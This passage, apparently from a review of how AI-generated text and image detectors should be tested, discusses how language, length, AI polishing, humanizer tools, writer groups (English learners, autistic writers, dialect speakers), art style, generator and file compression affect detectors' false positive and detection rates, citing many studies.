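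The size of the language gap depends on the detector and the genre. In Tufts and colleagues' test, RADAR caught 72% of AI-written dialogues in English, 13% in Chinese, 6% in Spanish and 4% in French. Binoculars caught 65% to 78% of the same dialogues, depending on the language, but only 13% of Chinese summaries. Detectors don't always do best in English. Kirichenko cites a 2023 method that reached an F1 of 0.968 in Russian and 0.825 in English when finding AI passages in scientific and educational texts.

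Machine-translated text is hard to detect even in a language that a detector handles well. On CoAT, a collection of 246,000 Russian texts by humans and 13 AI generators, Kirichenko reports detection accuracy of 99% for freely generated text, 77% for paraphrases and 62% for machine translations. A likely reason is that the original text limits the choices of any translator, human or machine. Tufts and colleagues found a similar drop for passages from novels translated into English. At a false positive rate of 1%, Binoculars detected 15% of AI translations from French, 19% from Spanish and 52% from Chinese.

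CoAT's accuracy figures don't show whether the errors were missed machine translations or wrongly flagged human ones. Kirichenko reviewed five Russian-language studies and found no reported false positive rates covering both formal and translated prose. A publisher of translated books should therefore measure a detector's false positive rate on human translations before relying on its flags.

### Length

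A short text gives a detector less evidence. Jabarian and Imas tested passages of under 50 words, about 8% of their collection, on their own. Pangram's FPR reached 2.5% and GPTZero's 3.3%, both on restaurant reviews. GPTZero also missed considerably more AI text than Pangram did. Originality.ai returned no score for some passages, so the researchers left it out of the comparison. Testers should count unscored passages, because skipping difficult texts can make a detector look more accurate.

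Many of the short texts in that study were reviews, so the effect of length is hard to separate from that of genre. Ozaman's 50-word excerpts allow a cleaner comparison because they come from the same collection of passages. Cutting passages to 50 words raised Fakespot's FPR from 25.5% to 87.6% and mDeBERTa's from 7.6% to 24.4%, but lowered TMR's from 81.4% to 14.2%. Testers therefore can't assume that short texts are always flagged more often.

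For mDeBERTa, Ozaman traces part of the rise to the training data. Of the AI passages, 18.5% had fewer than 120 words, compared with 0.5% of the human ones, so the classifier could learn to associate short texts with AI. Matching the lengths in the two classes and setting separate thresholds for short texts both address this.

The result for a long document depends on how the user combines verdicts on its parts. Pangram divides a document into windows and scores each one. In 2026, one track of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS rejected 178 submissions because Pangram had flagged a large share of their windows. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, point out that a paper is unlikely to reach such a share by mistake if errors in its windows are independent. But an author's style might cause errors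 throughout a paper, and the study's test texts were too short to check this.

Other rules make false flags more likely as the amount of text grows. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports higher FPRs per applicant than per essay, because each applicant submitted several essays. An FPR measured on windows or essays therefore can't be used as the FPR for whole papers or people.

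### Human drafts edited by AI

Many people write a draft and ask a model to polish it. Whether a detector is wrong to flag the polished text depends on the rules the detector's user wants to enforce, so a tester should report results for polished drafts separately from those for fully human and fully AI-written texts.

*Almost AI, Almost Human* (Saha and Feizi, 2025) introduces APT-Eval, a dataset for testing detectors on human writing polished by AI. It contains 300 human texts in six genres and 14,700 versions that five models edited to different degrees. Saha and Feizi ran twelve detectors on the originals and the edited versions. GLTR, a detector based on word predictability, flagged 6.8% of the originals but 41% of those to which GPT-4o had made "extremely minor" changes. It flagged 27% even when the instruction was to change 1% of the words.

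More editing did not reliably produce more flags. One RoBERTa detector flagged 48% of texts with minor polishing and 52% of those with major polishing. Flag rates also varied by genre. Depending on which model did the polishing, detectors flagged on average 33% to 56% of speeches with extremely minor edits, compared with 16% to 31% of paper abstracts edited to the same degree.

Newer tests of Pangram and GPTZero give very different rates for polished text, largely because their definitions differ.

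| Test | Editing | What counted as a flag | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and Feizi | "Extremely minor" edits by Llama 2 7B | Score above 0.01 (Pangram) or 0.03 (GPTZero) | 42.6% | 64.7% |
| Karr and colleagues, abstracts from 2013–2015 | Rewriting to improve the prose and sound more human | Score of at least 0.5 | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| Saha and colleagues, peer reviews | Grammar, flow and clarity, with content preserved | "AI" label | 3.1% | 3.4% |
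| Same reviews | Same | "AI" or "Mixed" label | 25.3% | 89.5% |

Saha and Feizi chose the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy on their own texts, and those thresholds were extremely low. Their rates therefore don't show what a customer would see at the default settings. Llama 2 may also have made larger changes than the instruction suggests, since about a third of its "extremely minor" versions were missing after the researchers removed edits that changed the meaning too much.

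Saha and colleagues' results are the most useful for policy because they report the "AI" and "Mixed" labels separately. On the unedited human reviews, Pangram gave no "AI" or "Mixed" labels and GPTZero labeled 1% as "AI". A conference that permits polishing and acts only on "AI" labels would wrongly accuse about 3% of the reviewers who polished their reviews. A conference that bans all AI use could act on "Mixed" labels too, but Pangram would still miss three quarters of the polished reviews. Acting on "Mixed" labels can also raise the FPR on human writing. According to *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, counting GPTZero's "mixed" label and relaxing its confidence requirement raised the FPR tenfold on admissions essays from before ChatGPT.

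How often Pangram labels polished reviews "AI" also depends on the model and prompt used. It labeled 0.5% of reviews polished by GPT-5 "AI", compared with 5.5% of those polished by a Qwen model. When the prompt included the paper under review or did not tell the model to preserve the content, models sometimes added new points, and Pangram labeled about 20% of the resulting reviews "AI".

*'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) recommends deciding in advance whether to look for any AI involvement or only for a large share of AI-written text. A third category for polished drafts can help, but it makes detection harder. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, adding this category reduced the mDeBERTa classifier's average F1 from 95.5% to 87.7%.

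Humanizers are tools that rewrite text to evade detectors, and results on them conflict. After Karr and colleagues ran AI-written texts through one called Undetectable AI, Pangram and GPTZero each flagged no more than 4% of them. Saha and colleagues used a tool from the same company, but Pangram still labeled 92.8% of fully AI-written reviews "AI" or "Mixed", and GPTZero labeled 86.7% "AI". The texts and definitions differed, and the software versions may have too, so a TPR on humanized text needs frequent retesting. Humanizers can also harm people who use them on their own work. The share of polished human reviews that GPTZero labeled "AI" rose from 3.0% to 65.6% after humanizing.

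### Which differences to expect

The effects below are starting points for choosing strata. Their sizes depend on the detector and on its threshold.

| Property | Effect on FPR | Effect on TPR | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genre, in English | Small for leading commercial detectors; large for some open ones | Varies widely for open detectors | Strong that it matters; weaker on the size, since genre and length often vary together |
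| Language outside the training data | Up to 81% for English-trained open detectors in Kazakh | Almost zero when those detectors' FPR is held near 1% | Strong for open detectors; thin for commercial ones |
| Translation | Largely unmeasured | Falls sharply for AI translations | Moderate: Tufts and colleagues found low TPRs, while CoAT gives only accuracy |
| Under 50 words | Often rises, but fell for one detector | Falls for some detectors | Moderate: one test of commercial detectors and one of cut passages in Kazakh |
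| Light polishing of a human draft | Rises, from about 3% to most texts, if the rules permit polishing | Low to high, depending on the detector, if the rules forbid it | Strong that flags increase; the amount depends on the definition of a flag |
| Newer generator | No direct effect at a fixed threshold | Can fall from over 80% to a few percent for open detectors | Moderate: large drops in news and fiction, but from few models |

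## Testing text across groups of writers, and separating the writer from the style

Testers can sort texts by who wrote them, as well as by genre, language and length, and check whether a detector wrongly flags some groups of writers more often than others. A detector receives only the text, so it can flag two groups at different rates only if their texts differ. The difference may run through all of a group's writing, such as a limited vocabulary, or may be specific to the sample, such as a different topic.

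Studies disagree about the size of the accuracy gaps between groups, mainly because they compare different writers, use different detectors and set different thresholds. Learners of English are the most consistently disadvantaged group, but even for them, an accurate detector with a suitable threshold can have almost no gap.

### The 2023 study of English learners

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues started the dispute with *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023). They ran seven widely used detectors on 91 Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL) essays from a Chinese educational forum and 88 essays by American eighth graders. The average FPR was 61.3% on the TOEFL essays and about 5% on the American ones. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged the same 18.

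The two sets of essays differ in more than the writers' first language. The American writers were about 13 or 14, and they wrote for a different purpose and on different questions. So the comparison alone can't show how much of the gap comes from writing in a second language.

Liang and colleagues' vocabulary experiment gives better evidence about the cause. When they had ChatGPT enrich the learners' word choices, the share of essays flagged fell to about 12%. They also had it simplify the word choices in the American essays, and the share flagged rose from 5.2% to 56.7%. The topics and arguments stayed much the same, so the change in wording must account for most of the effect. ChatGPT rewrote both sets, so its involvement can't explain why flags fell in one and rose in the other. It may have changed more than vocabulary, for instance by correcting grammar. Still, the result suggests that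 these detectors reacted to simple wording, and that a native speaker who writes simply would face a similar risk.

To see whether the same difference exists in professional writing, Liang and colleagues measured the perplexity of abstracts from 1,574 papers accepted by ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline was before ChatGPT's release. Authors based in countries where English is not the native language wrote more predictable abstracts on average. But country is a rough guide to first language. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, criticized another study for treating authors at US institutions as native speakers, since many grew up or trained elsewhere. Misclassifying writers this way mixes the two groups and tends to make a real gap look smaller.

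Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, but reviews still report very large gaps. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review focused on medical students, gives median FPRs of 55.7% for non-native writers and 3.2% for native writers across six experiments. It concludes that a non-native student is about 17 times as likely to face a false accusation. That ratio applies to the detectors in those six experiments, so a university can't assume that the product it has bought has the same ratio.

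### Tests in which everyone does the same task

In a 2024 study of about 10,000 essays from the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), Jiang and colleagues found no evidence that purpose-built detectors disadvantaged non-native writers. Native and non-native candidates take the same test, which removes the differences in age and task that complicate Liang and colleagues' comparison.

Standardized tests also make detection easier. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, points out that the questions and time limits are fixed, and that supervised test sessions supply many essays known to be human-written. A developer can therefore train a detector on the population it will check, including non-native writers. Hao, who like Jiang works at ETS, the organization that runs the GRE, reports that perplexity is a highly effective signal for GRE essays, although Liang and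 colleagues blamed the same kind of signal for the false flags on TOEFL essays. It probably works better on GRE essays because a detector trained on them has learned how predictable real candidates' prose is.

Few universities could reproduce these conditions, because their assignments change and many students write at home. Hao warns that classifiers trained directly on raw text can lose much of their accuracy on new questions or genres. A detector found to treat groups of writers equally may also stop doing so when the questions or genres change.

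A very low overall FPR does limit how badly a detector can treat a large group. Even if every false flag fell on one group,

group's FPR ≤ overall FPR ÷ group's share of the human-written texts.

If a detector's overall FPR is 0.5%, the FPR for a group that writes 20% of the texts can be at most 2.5%, but for a group that writes 1% of them it can be as high as 50%. A low overall FPR therefore rules out a high FPR for a large group but not for a small one, so small groups need to be tested separately.

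*The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) reports that Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, found a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than the company's 300-word minimum. This supports enforcing the minimum. It is weaker evidence of equal treatment in longer texts, because a small sample can fail to reveal a real difference and Turnitin has a commercial interest in the result.

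Giving everyone the same task doesn't help if the measure of error is unsuitable. *Who Writes What* used 5,138 essays by 2,569 people, most of them Asian learners of English, who all wrote about the same two topics. Accuracy varied with English proficiency for all ten detectors, but not always to the learners' disadvantage. Binoculars was 90% accurate for native speakers and 94% to 95% accurate for learners.

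These figures are weak evidence about false flags because only 8% of the texts were human essays. For each one, there were 12 by models instructed to imitate a writer of a given proficiency. If false flags alone caused the five-point drop in accuracy, the FPR would have to be about 65 points higher for native speakers than for learners. It is much more likely that Binoculars missed more of the AI essays that imitated native speakers. The sample also included only 73 native speakers.

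### Sixteen detectors on American school essays

*Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) is the largest study of several writer attributes at once. It combined three public collections of persuasive essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, for a total of 41,743 essays, 10,664 of them by English learners. Each essay comes with a record of the student's gender, race or ethnicity, English-learner status and economic disadvantage.

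For each of 16 detectors, they fitted a regression that predicted the detector's errors from these four attributes and the essay's length and perplexity. This gave 64 effects, one for each combination of detector and attribute. Twelve counted as important because they passed a strict significance test (p below 0.00016) and contributed at least 5% of what the regression explained.

Four of the twelve effects concerned English learners, and in all four cases the detector was more likely to flag them. Five concerned economic status, with three detectors more likely to flag better-off students and two more likely to flag disadvantaged ones. Two concerned race and one concerned gender.

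The table gives results for English learners on seven of the detectors. A positive number means higher scores or more false flags for learners. Only the first four detectors show important effects.

| Detector | AUROC | Raw difference in average score | Effect after adjustment (log-odds) | Share of what the regression explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeTeCtive, MAGE version | 0.477 | +0.180 | +0.249 | 79.1% |
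| Ghostbuster | 0.667 | +0.143 | +0.945 | 6.5% |
| ZipPy | 0.262 | +0.135 | +0.286 | 14.8% |
| BiScope, essay version | 0.805 | +0.016 | +0.280 | 5.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.907 | +0.010 | +0.475 | 0.5% |
| RADAR | 0.706 | −0.006 | +0.470 | 0.8% |
| Desklib | 0.994 | +0.001 | +0.274 | 0.04% |

All seven adjusted effects are statistically significant, but several raw differences are tiny. With more than 40,000 essays, even a trivial difference can be significant. The last column can also be misleading, because it shows shares of only the variation that the regression explains, which may be small. BiScope's essay version qualified as an important case even though its raw difference was only 0.016.

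Six of the 16 detectors had AUROCs below 0.5, which means that they tended to rank human essays above AI-written ones. Those six produced half of the twelve important effects, including two of the four against English learners. No school should use such a detector, whatever its record on bias. The regression tended to explain errors less well for detectors with higher AUROCs (a correlation of −0.49), so choosing a more accurate detector will often give a school a fairer one. Desklib, the most accurate, had raw differences of less than 0.01 for all four attributes.

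Before adjustment, RADAR scored learners' essays slightly lower than other students' essays, but the adjusted effect was clearly against learners. The adjusted effect compares learners with other students whose essays have the same length and perplexity. If learners tend to write essays of a length or predictability that RADAR scores lower, the raw difference can hide a disadvantage that appears only between otherwise similar essays.

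The study's thresholds limit what a school can conclude from it. Stowe and colleagues set each threshold near the equal error rate, where the share of human texts that the detector flags equals the share of AI texts that it misses. This is a reasonable way to compare detectors, but the FPR is far too high for accusing students. The precision and recall reported for Binoculars imply an FPR of about 12% on the benchmark texts. At a threshold that allows an FPR of 1%, the detector flags only the most machine-like human essays, and the mix of writers among them may be quite different.

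### When attributes combine

An average for each attribute can hide what happens to students who share several, such as those who are Asian, poor and learning English. Stowe and colleagues therefore divided the essays into 16 subgroups, one for each combination of the four attributes. Six detectors were significantly more likely to flag at least one subgroup of non-White English learners than the rest of the students, while only one detector did this for a subgroup of White English learners. They conclude that the bias falls disproportionately on non-White English learners.

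That may be true, but counting significant results is a poor way to show it. The collection had 9,443 essays by non-White learners and 1,221 by White learners, so a gap of the same size was much more likely to reach significance in the larger group. The MAGE version of DeTeCtive had an excess of 0.10 for economically disadvantaged White boys who were learning English, compared with 0.15 to 0.16 for the subgroups of non-White learners. That gap is much smaller than a count of six detectors against one suggests.

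A better test compares the gaps directly. Suppose a detector flags 15% of non-White learners' essays and 5% of other non-White students' essays, a gap of 10 points. If the rates for White students are 10% and 4%, their gap is 6 points. The difference between the two gaps, 4 points, is called an interaction. It estimates how much more being a learner raises the flag rate for non-White students than for White students. Its margin of error depends on all four subgroups, so one small subgroup can make the estimate imprecise.

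Broad categories can also hide opposite results for the groups within them. When Stowe and colleagues split non-White students into five categories, most detectors that showed a difference were more likely to flag Asian and Pacific Islander students and less likely to flag Black students. These comparisons did not adjust for learner status or economic disadvantage, so they don't show how much of the difference is associated with race itself.

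The gap between groups in detector scores may also differ from the gap in accusations. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork. Black teenagers reported this about twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. The survey relied on the teenagers' own accounts, but it suggests that a school should check whom its teachers accuse as well as whom its detector flags.

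Stowe and colleagues also asked three experts to judge a balanced set of human essays and continuations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The experts were right 45% to 53% of the time, about as good as guessing, and showed no significant bias. This is only weak evidence that people are fairer than detectors, because each expert judged about 230 to 320 texts, so even a large bias could have gone undetected. One expert's results differed by 0.18 between the two economic groups, about as much as the largest gap for English learners in the table, but this difference was not significant.

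### The same detector at another threshold

In *BAID*, Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025) found that Desklib, at its default threshold, wrongly flagged 23% of English learners' essays and 15% of other students' essays. Stowe and colleagues found almost no gap for Desklib, using a threshold that gave it an FPR of about 2% on their benchmark. Both teams used essays from the ASAP 2.0 collection, though their samples were not identical.

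The threshold is the most likely reason for the different results. As a stricter threshold pushes both groups' FPRs toward zero, the gap in percentage points must eventually shrink, but the ratio between them may not. With rates of 0.2% and 0.1%, the groups are only a tenth of a point apart, but the first receives false flags twice as often. Testers should therefore measure group gaps at the threshold they intend to use and report each group's rate.

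BAID contains 208,166 pairs of human texts and AI rewrites, sorted by 41 attributes of the writer or the text. It gives the share of human texts that each of four detectors classified correctly, and the FPR is the remaining share. The table shows the results for Desklib.

| Writers or variety of English | FPR | Comparison | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| English learners | 23% | Other students | 15% |
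| Students with a disability | 19% | Students without one | 16% |
| American Indian and Alaska Native students | 35% | White students | 14% |
| Bloggers in their forties | 20% | Teenage bloggers | 8% |
| African American Vernacular English | 80% | Standard American English | 65% |
| Singaporean English (Singlish) | 74% | Standard American English | 65% |

The 35% comes from a sample of only 184, so the true rate could be several points higher or lower, but 35% is still well above the rate for White students. Stowe and colleagues found no significant difference for this group with any detector, but they had only 208 essays from the group and warn that a sample this small can't rule out bias.

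The dialect results depend heavily on the kind of text. The samples were mostly tweets and text messages, and Desklib flagged 65% of those in Standard American English. It flagged the other two varieties 9 to 15 percentage points more often. Dialect may explain that gap, but the samples also came from different collections, with different topics and perhaps different lengths. To isolate the effect of dialect, a tester would need messages of the same length and purpose in each variety.

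Another detector, a small classifier called E5, flagged 65% of human messages in Singlish and 3% of those in Standard American English. It flagged 9% of the AI versions in Singlish, so a flag on a Singlish message was evidence that a human wrote it. BAID also compares Generation Z slang with standard English, but the size of the gap between the two is unclear because its results for human and AI texts imply different false positive rates for the standard-English sample.

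Desklib's results for bloggers show that error rates aren't always higher for groups usually considered disadvantaged. E5 had the same pattern, with an FPR of 45% for teenagers and 72% for bloggers in their forties. Older bloggers may write more formally or choose different subjects. Basu and colleagues work for Superhuman, the company behind Grammarly, which offers its own AI detector. They did not test that detector.

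### Autistic writers

Some autistic students and academics have suspected that their writing style leads to false accusations of using AI. Chambers and Kelley tested this on 59,947 posts from Reddit, a discussion site. They compared posts from 13 forums about autism with posts from 12 general forums that had a similar personal style, and took only one post from each user. The detector was a RoBERTa model that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognize text generated by GPT-2.

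The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. Posts from the autism forums were shorter on average, and the detector flagged short posts more often, so Chambers and Kelley repeated the test on 33,216 longer posts, each cut to exactly 300 words. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%, a difference of about five posts in a thousand. After they adjusted for other features of the text, the odds of a flag were 50% higher for posts from the autism forums.

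The explanation given for English learners, that their writing has low perplexity, doesn't seem to fit here. Posts from the autism forums were, if anything, slightly less predictable than the others, and their sentence lengths varied slightly more. Chambers and Kelley note that descriptions of autistic language include repetition and unusual phrasing, but did not identify the feature that raised the scores.

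They inferred who was probably autistic from the choice of forum. Some people in the autism forums are not autistic, and some in the general forums are, which would tend to make a real gap look smaller. Differences in topic could instead create a gap unrelated to how autistic people write. Some posts were also recent enough that AI could have written them. The study is a good reason to test current detectors on work by people who have confirmed their diagnosis, but its results can't be used to estimate those detectors' error rate.

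Chambers and Kelley briefly tried a second free tool. It returned the same scores as the OpenAI detector to two decimal places, which suggests it was running the same model. A school that uses a second detector to check a flag from the first may therefore be running the same model twice.

### One author, before and after editing

Comparisons between groups of writers always leave some doubt about whether topic, task or ability explains a difference in detector scores. Park and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the same documents before and after editing. They obtained 135,389 pairs from Wordvice, a company that employs native English speakers to edit manuscripts and application essays by non-native writers. Each pair has the same author and content, so any change in a detector's score comes from the editing.

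The same kind of editing raised some detectors' scores and lowered others'. The table shows the share of documents from 2018 to 2022 that each of four detectors flagged.

| Detector | Original | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| MAGE, a trained classifier | 21.9% | 8.9% |
| RADAR, a trained classifier | 75.8% | 70.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, based on predictability | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| LastDE+, based on predictability | 19.5% | 26.4% |

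A second set of results for the same years has somewhat different rates, but the changes for these four detectors are in the same direction. Heavier editing generally produced larger score changes. MAGE's average score fell by 0.03 in the most lightly edited fifth of documents and by 0.21 in the most heavily edited fifth. But the amount of editing explained at most 4% of the variation in score changes, so it was a poor predictor of how any one document's score would change.

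These results suggest that not all detectors penalize non-native style. A native speaker's corrections would cut an author's risk of a false flag by more than half under MAGE but raise it by about a third under LastDE+. Smirnov's trained detector behaved more like LastDE+, giving non-native writers' essays higher scores after light grammar corrections. Authors can't protect themselves by polishing their prose unless they know which detector a journal uses and how it responds to such changes.

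Editing affected detectors' results less in documents from 2023 to 2025, where it cut MAGE's flag rate by only 3 points, possibly because many authors had already polished their drafts with a chatbot and left the editor less to change. A vendor testing on recent documents could therefore get a reassuring result that would not hold for authors who avoid AI, so a test of human writing should use older documents or drafts of known origin.

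The study is much less informative about absolute error rates. The 13 detectors use different scales, so Park and colleagues converted every score to a range from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5. The log-likelihood detector therefore flagged any text whose tokens had an average log-probability above −5 under the model, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.7% per token. Nearly all ordinary prose meets that condition, so an FPR close to 100% was almost inevitable. A user who calibrated the detector would get a very different rate.

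The near-zero FPR for Binoculars may also be misleading. A low Binoculars ratio normally indicates machine-written text, but the published conversion formula gives higher AI scores to higher ratios. Unless the researchers had already inverted the ratio, the result does not show that Binoculars is safe to use on text by non-native authors. RADAR, MAGE and the RoBERTa detector already produced probabilities and needed no conversion, so their rates are closer to what a user of the default settings would see.

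Park and colleagues had no manuscripts by native speakers, so they could not measure a gap between native and non-native authors. They also had no AI-written manuscripts and tested no commercial detectors. They did show that a human editor's changes to style can change a detector's verdict while the author and content stay the same.

### What a gap between groups shows

A detector that always gives the same score to the same text can't favor one of two people who submit identical essays. The gap between any two groups would therefore disappear if a researcher could adjust for every feature of the text, so an adjusted gap of zero doesn't prove that a detector treats groups equally in practice.

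Suppose a detector wrongly flags 20% of texts in a plain style and 2% of texts in a varied style, whoever wrote them. Learners of English use the plain style more often.

| Writers | Share of texts in plain style | FPR, plain style | FPR, varied style | Overall FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English learners | 70% | 20% | 2% | 14.6% |
| Native speakers | 20% | 20% | 2% | 5.6% |

An analyst who adjusts for style will find no difference between the groups. Learners still receive false flags 2.6 times as often.

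Testers should adjust for a difference between groups if it comes from how the sample was collected, but not if it will also exist when people use the detector. If the learners in a test wrote about smoking and the native speakers wrote about their holidays, the tester should match the topics or adjust for them. If learners' essays are more predictable because they know fewer words, their real coursework will be more predictable too, and adjusting for this would hide errors that they will experience. Length can be either kind of difference. A tester should adjust for it if a researcher cut one group's texts short, but not if that group writes shorter answers to the same exam question.

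A raw gap on comparable work, measured at the threshold the institution will use, supports the conclusion that this detector wrongly flags this group more often on this kind of work. The institution can act on that finding without knowing the cause. The gap doesn't show that the detector has identified the writers' background, how often another detector makes errors, or whether a particular member of the group used AI.

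The remedy depends on the cause of the gap. If short answers produce most of it, a minimum length may be enough. If plain vocabulary does, the institution may need a detector trained on similar writers, or may have to stop using a detector for that work. Adjusted comparisons and experiments like those of Liang and Park help identify the cause.

A student whose own essay is falsely flagged faces the same accusation whether the detector reacted to second-language grammar, a plain style or a habit of formal writing. A vendor that attributes a gap between groups of writers to style explains the errors but does not reduce them.

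A remedy based only on group membership can miss most of those errors. In a class of 1,000 honest students, 100 of them English learners, a detector with the rates in the last table would wrongly flag about 15 learners and 50 native speakers. Of those native speakers, 36 would have written in the plain style. Exempting learners would remove fewer than a quarter of the false flags. The university would have to test texts by style as well as by writer group to find the rest.

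## Testing images across subjects, art styles and file conditions

A detector's accuracy on images depends on the model that generated them, their subject, art style and resolution, how the file has been compressed or resized, and whether AI made all or only part of the picture. In current tests, the generator and the processing of the file matter most. Subject has less effect on how well detectors rank AI images above real ones, but at a fixed threshold, detectors still wrongly flag some kinds of real picture much more often than others.

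### Generator and subject

In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) collected 1.43 million real and AI-made images, with the AI-made ones coming from 42 text-to-image models. To compare subjects fairly, they had a model describe each real image and gave the description to several generators as a prompt. The real and AI-made images therefore show similar things, so a detector gains little by learning which subjects are usually AI-made.

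Sixteen detectors were tested on a subset of difficult, high-quality images from seven generators. The average AUROC varied by about 0.31 between generators, from 0.61 for Kandinsky 5 to 0.93 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large-Turbo. It varied by only about 0.05 between content categories.

A tester who uses different generators for different subjects can mistake the generator's effect for the subject's. A similar problem arose with image noise in *REALIS*, where the AUROC rose from 0.73 in the least noisy fifth of images to 0.81 in the noisiest. When Gushchin and colleagues gave every generator equal weight in each fifth, the AUROC stayed between 0.774 and 0.781. Noisy images had seemed easier to detect only because more of them came from easily detected generators.

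The small gap between subjects is an average over 16 detectors, so it can hide larger gaps in opposite directions. The researchers also removed images dominated by text. *TextFake* (2026) tests models on such images. Google's Gemini correctly classified 83.6% of those on culture and entertainment and 76.7% of those on politics and the military. Claude did worse on culture (68.9%) than on politics (76.9%), so neither topic was harder for both models.

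People's error rates are uneven too. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), lay participants judged ten categories of image that might serve as legal evidence, and in every category they rejected more than 27.5% of the real images. They rejected real receipts and lists most often. With photographs of damaged electronics, they more often made the opposite mistake, accepting 43.1% of the synthetic images. An organization that has staff check a detector's flags should therefore test the staff on the same strata as the detector.

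### Similar rankings, different false positive rates

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so if all images of one kind score higher, their AUROC can stay the same while more of the real ones exceed the threshold. Gushchin and colleagues found this pattern when they sorted images by an automated estimate of how attractive people would find them. With generators weighted equally, the AUROC stayed at 0.76 to 0.77 across the groups. But at a threshold of 0.5, the average FPR (the share of real images wrongly flagged) rose from 8.8% in the least attractive fifth to 16.0% in the most attractive, while the share of AI images missed fell from 58.4% to 45.0%.

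On images with more faces, detectors had a slightly higher AUROC and fewer false flags, but they missed at least as many AI images. In the two highest-resolution fifths of images, they missed considerably more AI images, although the FPR was relatively low. High-resolution images may also show different subjects, so resolution may not be the only cause.

The default threshold suits some detectors much better than others. Of the detectors that Gushchin and colleagues trained on their own data, three flagged fewer than 1% of real images at the default of 0.5, while Effort flagged 52% to 59%. Another, DMID, had an AUROC of about 0.92 on one generator's images but caught only 35% of them at that threshold.

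### Art styles

*Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, from August 2026, is the largest test by art style in this literature. It took five detectors trained on human art and the output of two older generators, and tested them on 10,000 human artworks and 10,000 images from a newer model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Both sets were split evenly across ten styles. The study based its prompts on the human works and kept the detectors' original thresholds.

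Overall, the detectors caught between 42% and 57% of the new images and wrongly flagged 0.2% to 8.2% of the human ones. On average, they caught 33.7% of AI images in the style of realism and 75.8% in the style of ukiyo-e, a tradition of Japanese prints and paintings. They caught fewer than 57% in every other style. The reported accuracies imply that they wrongly flagged, on average, about 2% of human images in realism and 1% in ukiyo-e, so the two styles differ mainly in how many AI images the detectors miss. A gallery that relied on these detectors to certify realist paintings as human-made would make many false claims.

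A test on familiar generators would have missed this gap. On images from the two older models, the best detector's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on human and AI images, was at least 99.4% in every style. On the new model's images, it fell to 69.4% for realism and 96.6% for ukiyo-e. Testers therefore need images from a new generator in every style, because good results on older generators are weak evidence of accuracy on a newer one.

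AI-generated ukiyo-e may have been easy to detect because the new model imitated the style poorly. By a standard measure of the difference between two image collections, the model's ukiyo-e images were much further from the human works (139) than two random halves of the human works were from each other (83). For realism, the model's images were closer to the human works (118) than the two halves were to each other (130). The detectors could lose their advantage on ukiyo-e if a generator learns to imitate it better.

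Accuracy can also vary by artist. *Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation in Art* (2025) tested whether general-purpose models that accept images could identify paintings by human painters, using real works by 128 artists and AI imitations of their work. The models' accuracy on real works was lowest for M.C. Escher, but their accuracy on AI imitations of his work was among the highest. They probably tended to class anything that looked like an Escher as AI-made. A test using only imitations would have made them seem highly accurate on his style.

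Anime needs its own test because most detectors were designed with photographs in mind, and anime has flatter coloring and more exaggerated shapes. *AniPrO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats drawings that AI has partly repainted as a third class, alongside human drawings and fully AI-generated ones.

### Compression, resizing and blur

Websites often compress and resize uploads, which removes fine detail that many detectors rely on. Some studies choose a new threshold for each kind of processing, which hides the resulting loss of accuracy. A platform can't do that if it doesn't know how each file was processed. In *Fixed-Threshold Evaluation of a Hybrid CNN-ViT for AI-Generated Image Detection*, Khan and Jion (2025) instead set each threshold once, on unprocessed images, and kept it for the processed ones.

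The table gives the accuracy of two detectors on 7,000 photographic images. Half the images were AI-made, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. One detector is a convolutional network, which builds its result from small groups of neighboring pixels, and the other is a vision transformer, which compares patches across the whole image.

| Processing | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
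|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 92.9% |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 70.7% | 89.4% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 61.5% | 88.4% |
| Moderate blur | 56.7% | 78.8% |
| Reduced to half size | 56.4% | 80.5% |

The convolutional network is slightly more accurate on untouched files and far less accurate on nearly all the kinds of files a social media site would supply. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the additional errors are false flags or missed AI images. Khan and Jion set the thresholds on the same 7,000 images, so the accuracies in the first row are somewhat inflated.

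Their comparison of photographs with art is much weaker. They conclude that art is easier, because the average AUROC over three training runs was about 0.90 for art and 0.75 for photographs. But in their single-run results photographs scored higher, at 0.97 to 0.98, compared with 0.91 to 0.94 for art. The detectors could also have learned to recognize the source of the art, because all the AI art came from one source and all the human art from another.

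In the art test, detectors missed many AI images at a strict threshold. With the FPR set near 1%, the reported scores imply that the convolutional network caught about half of the AI artworks and a hybrid of the two designs caught about a quarter, even though the hybrid had the higher AUROC. Fewer than half of the 195 test images were made by humans, so an FPR near 1% corresponds to a single misclassified image.

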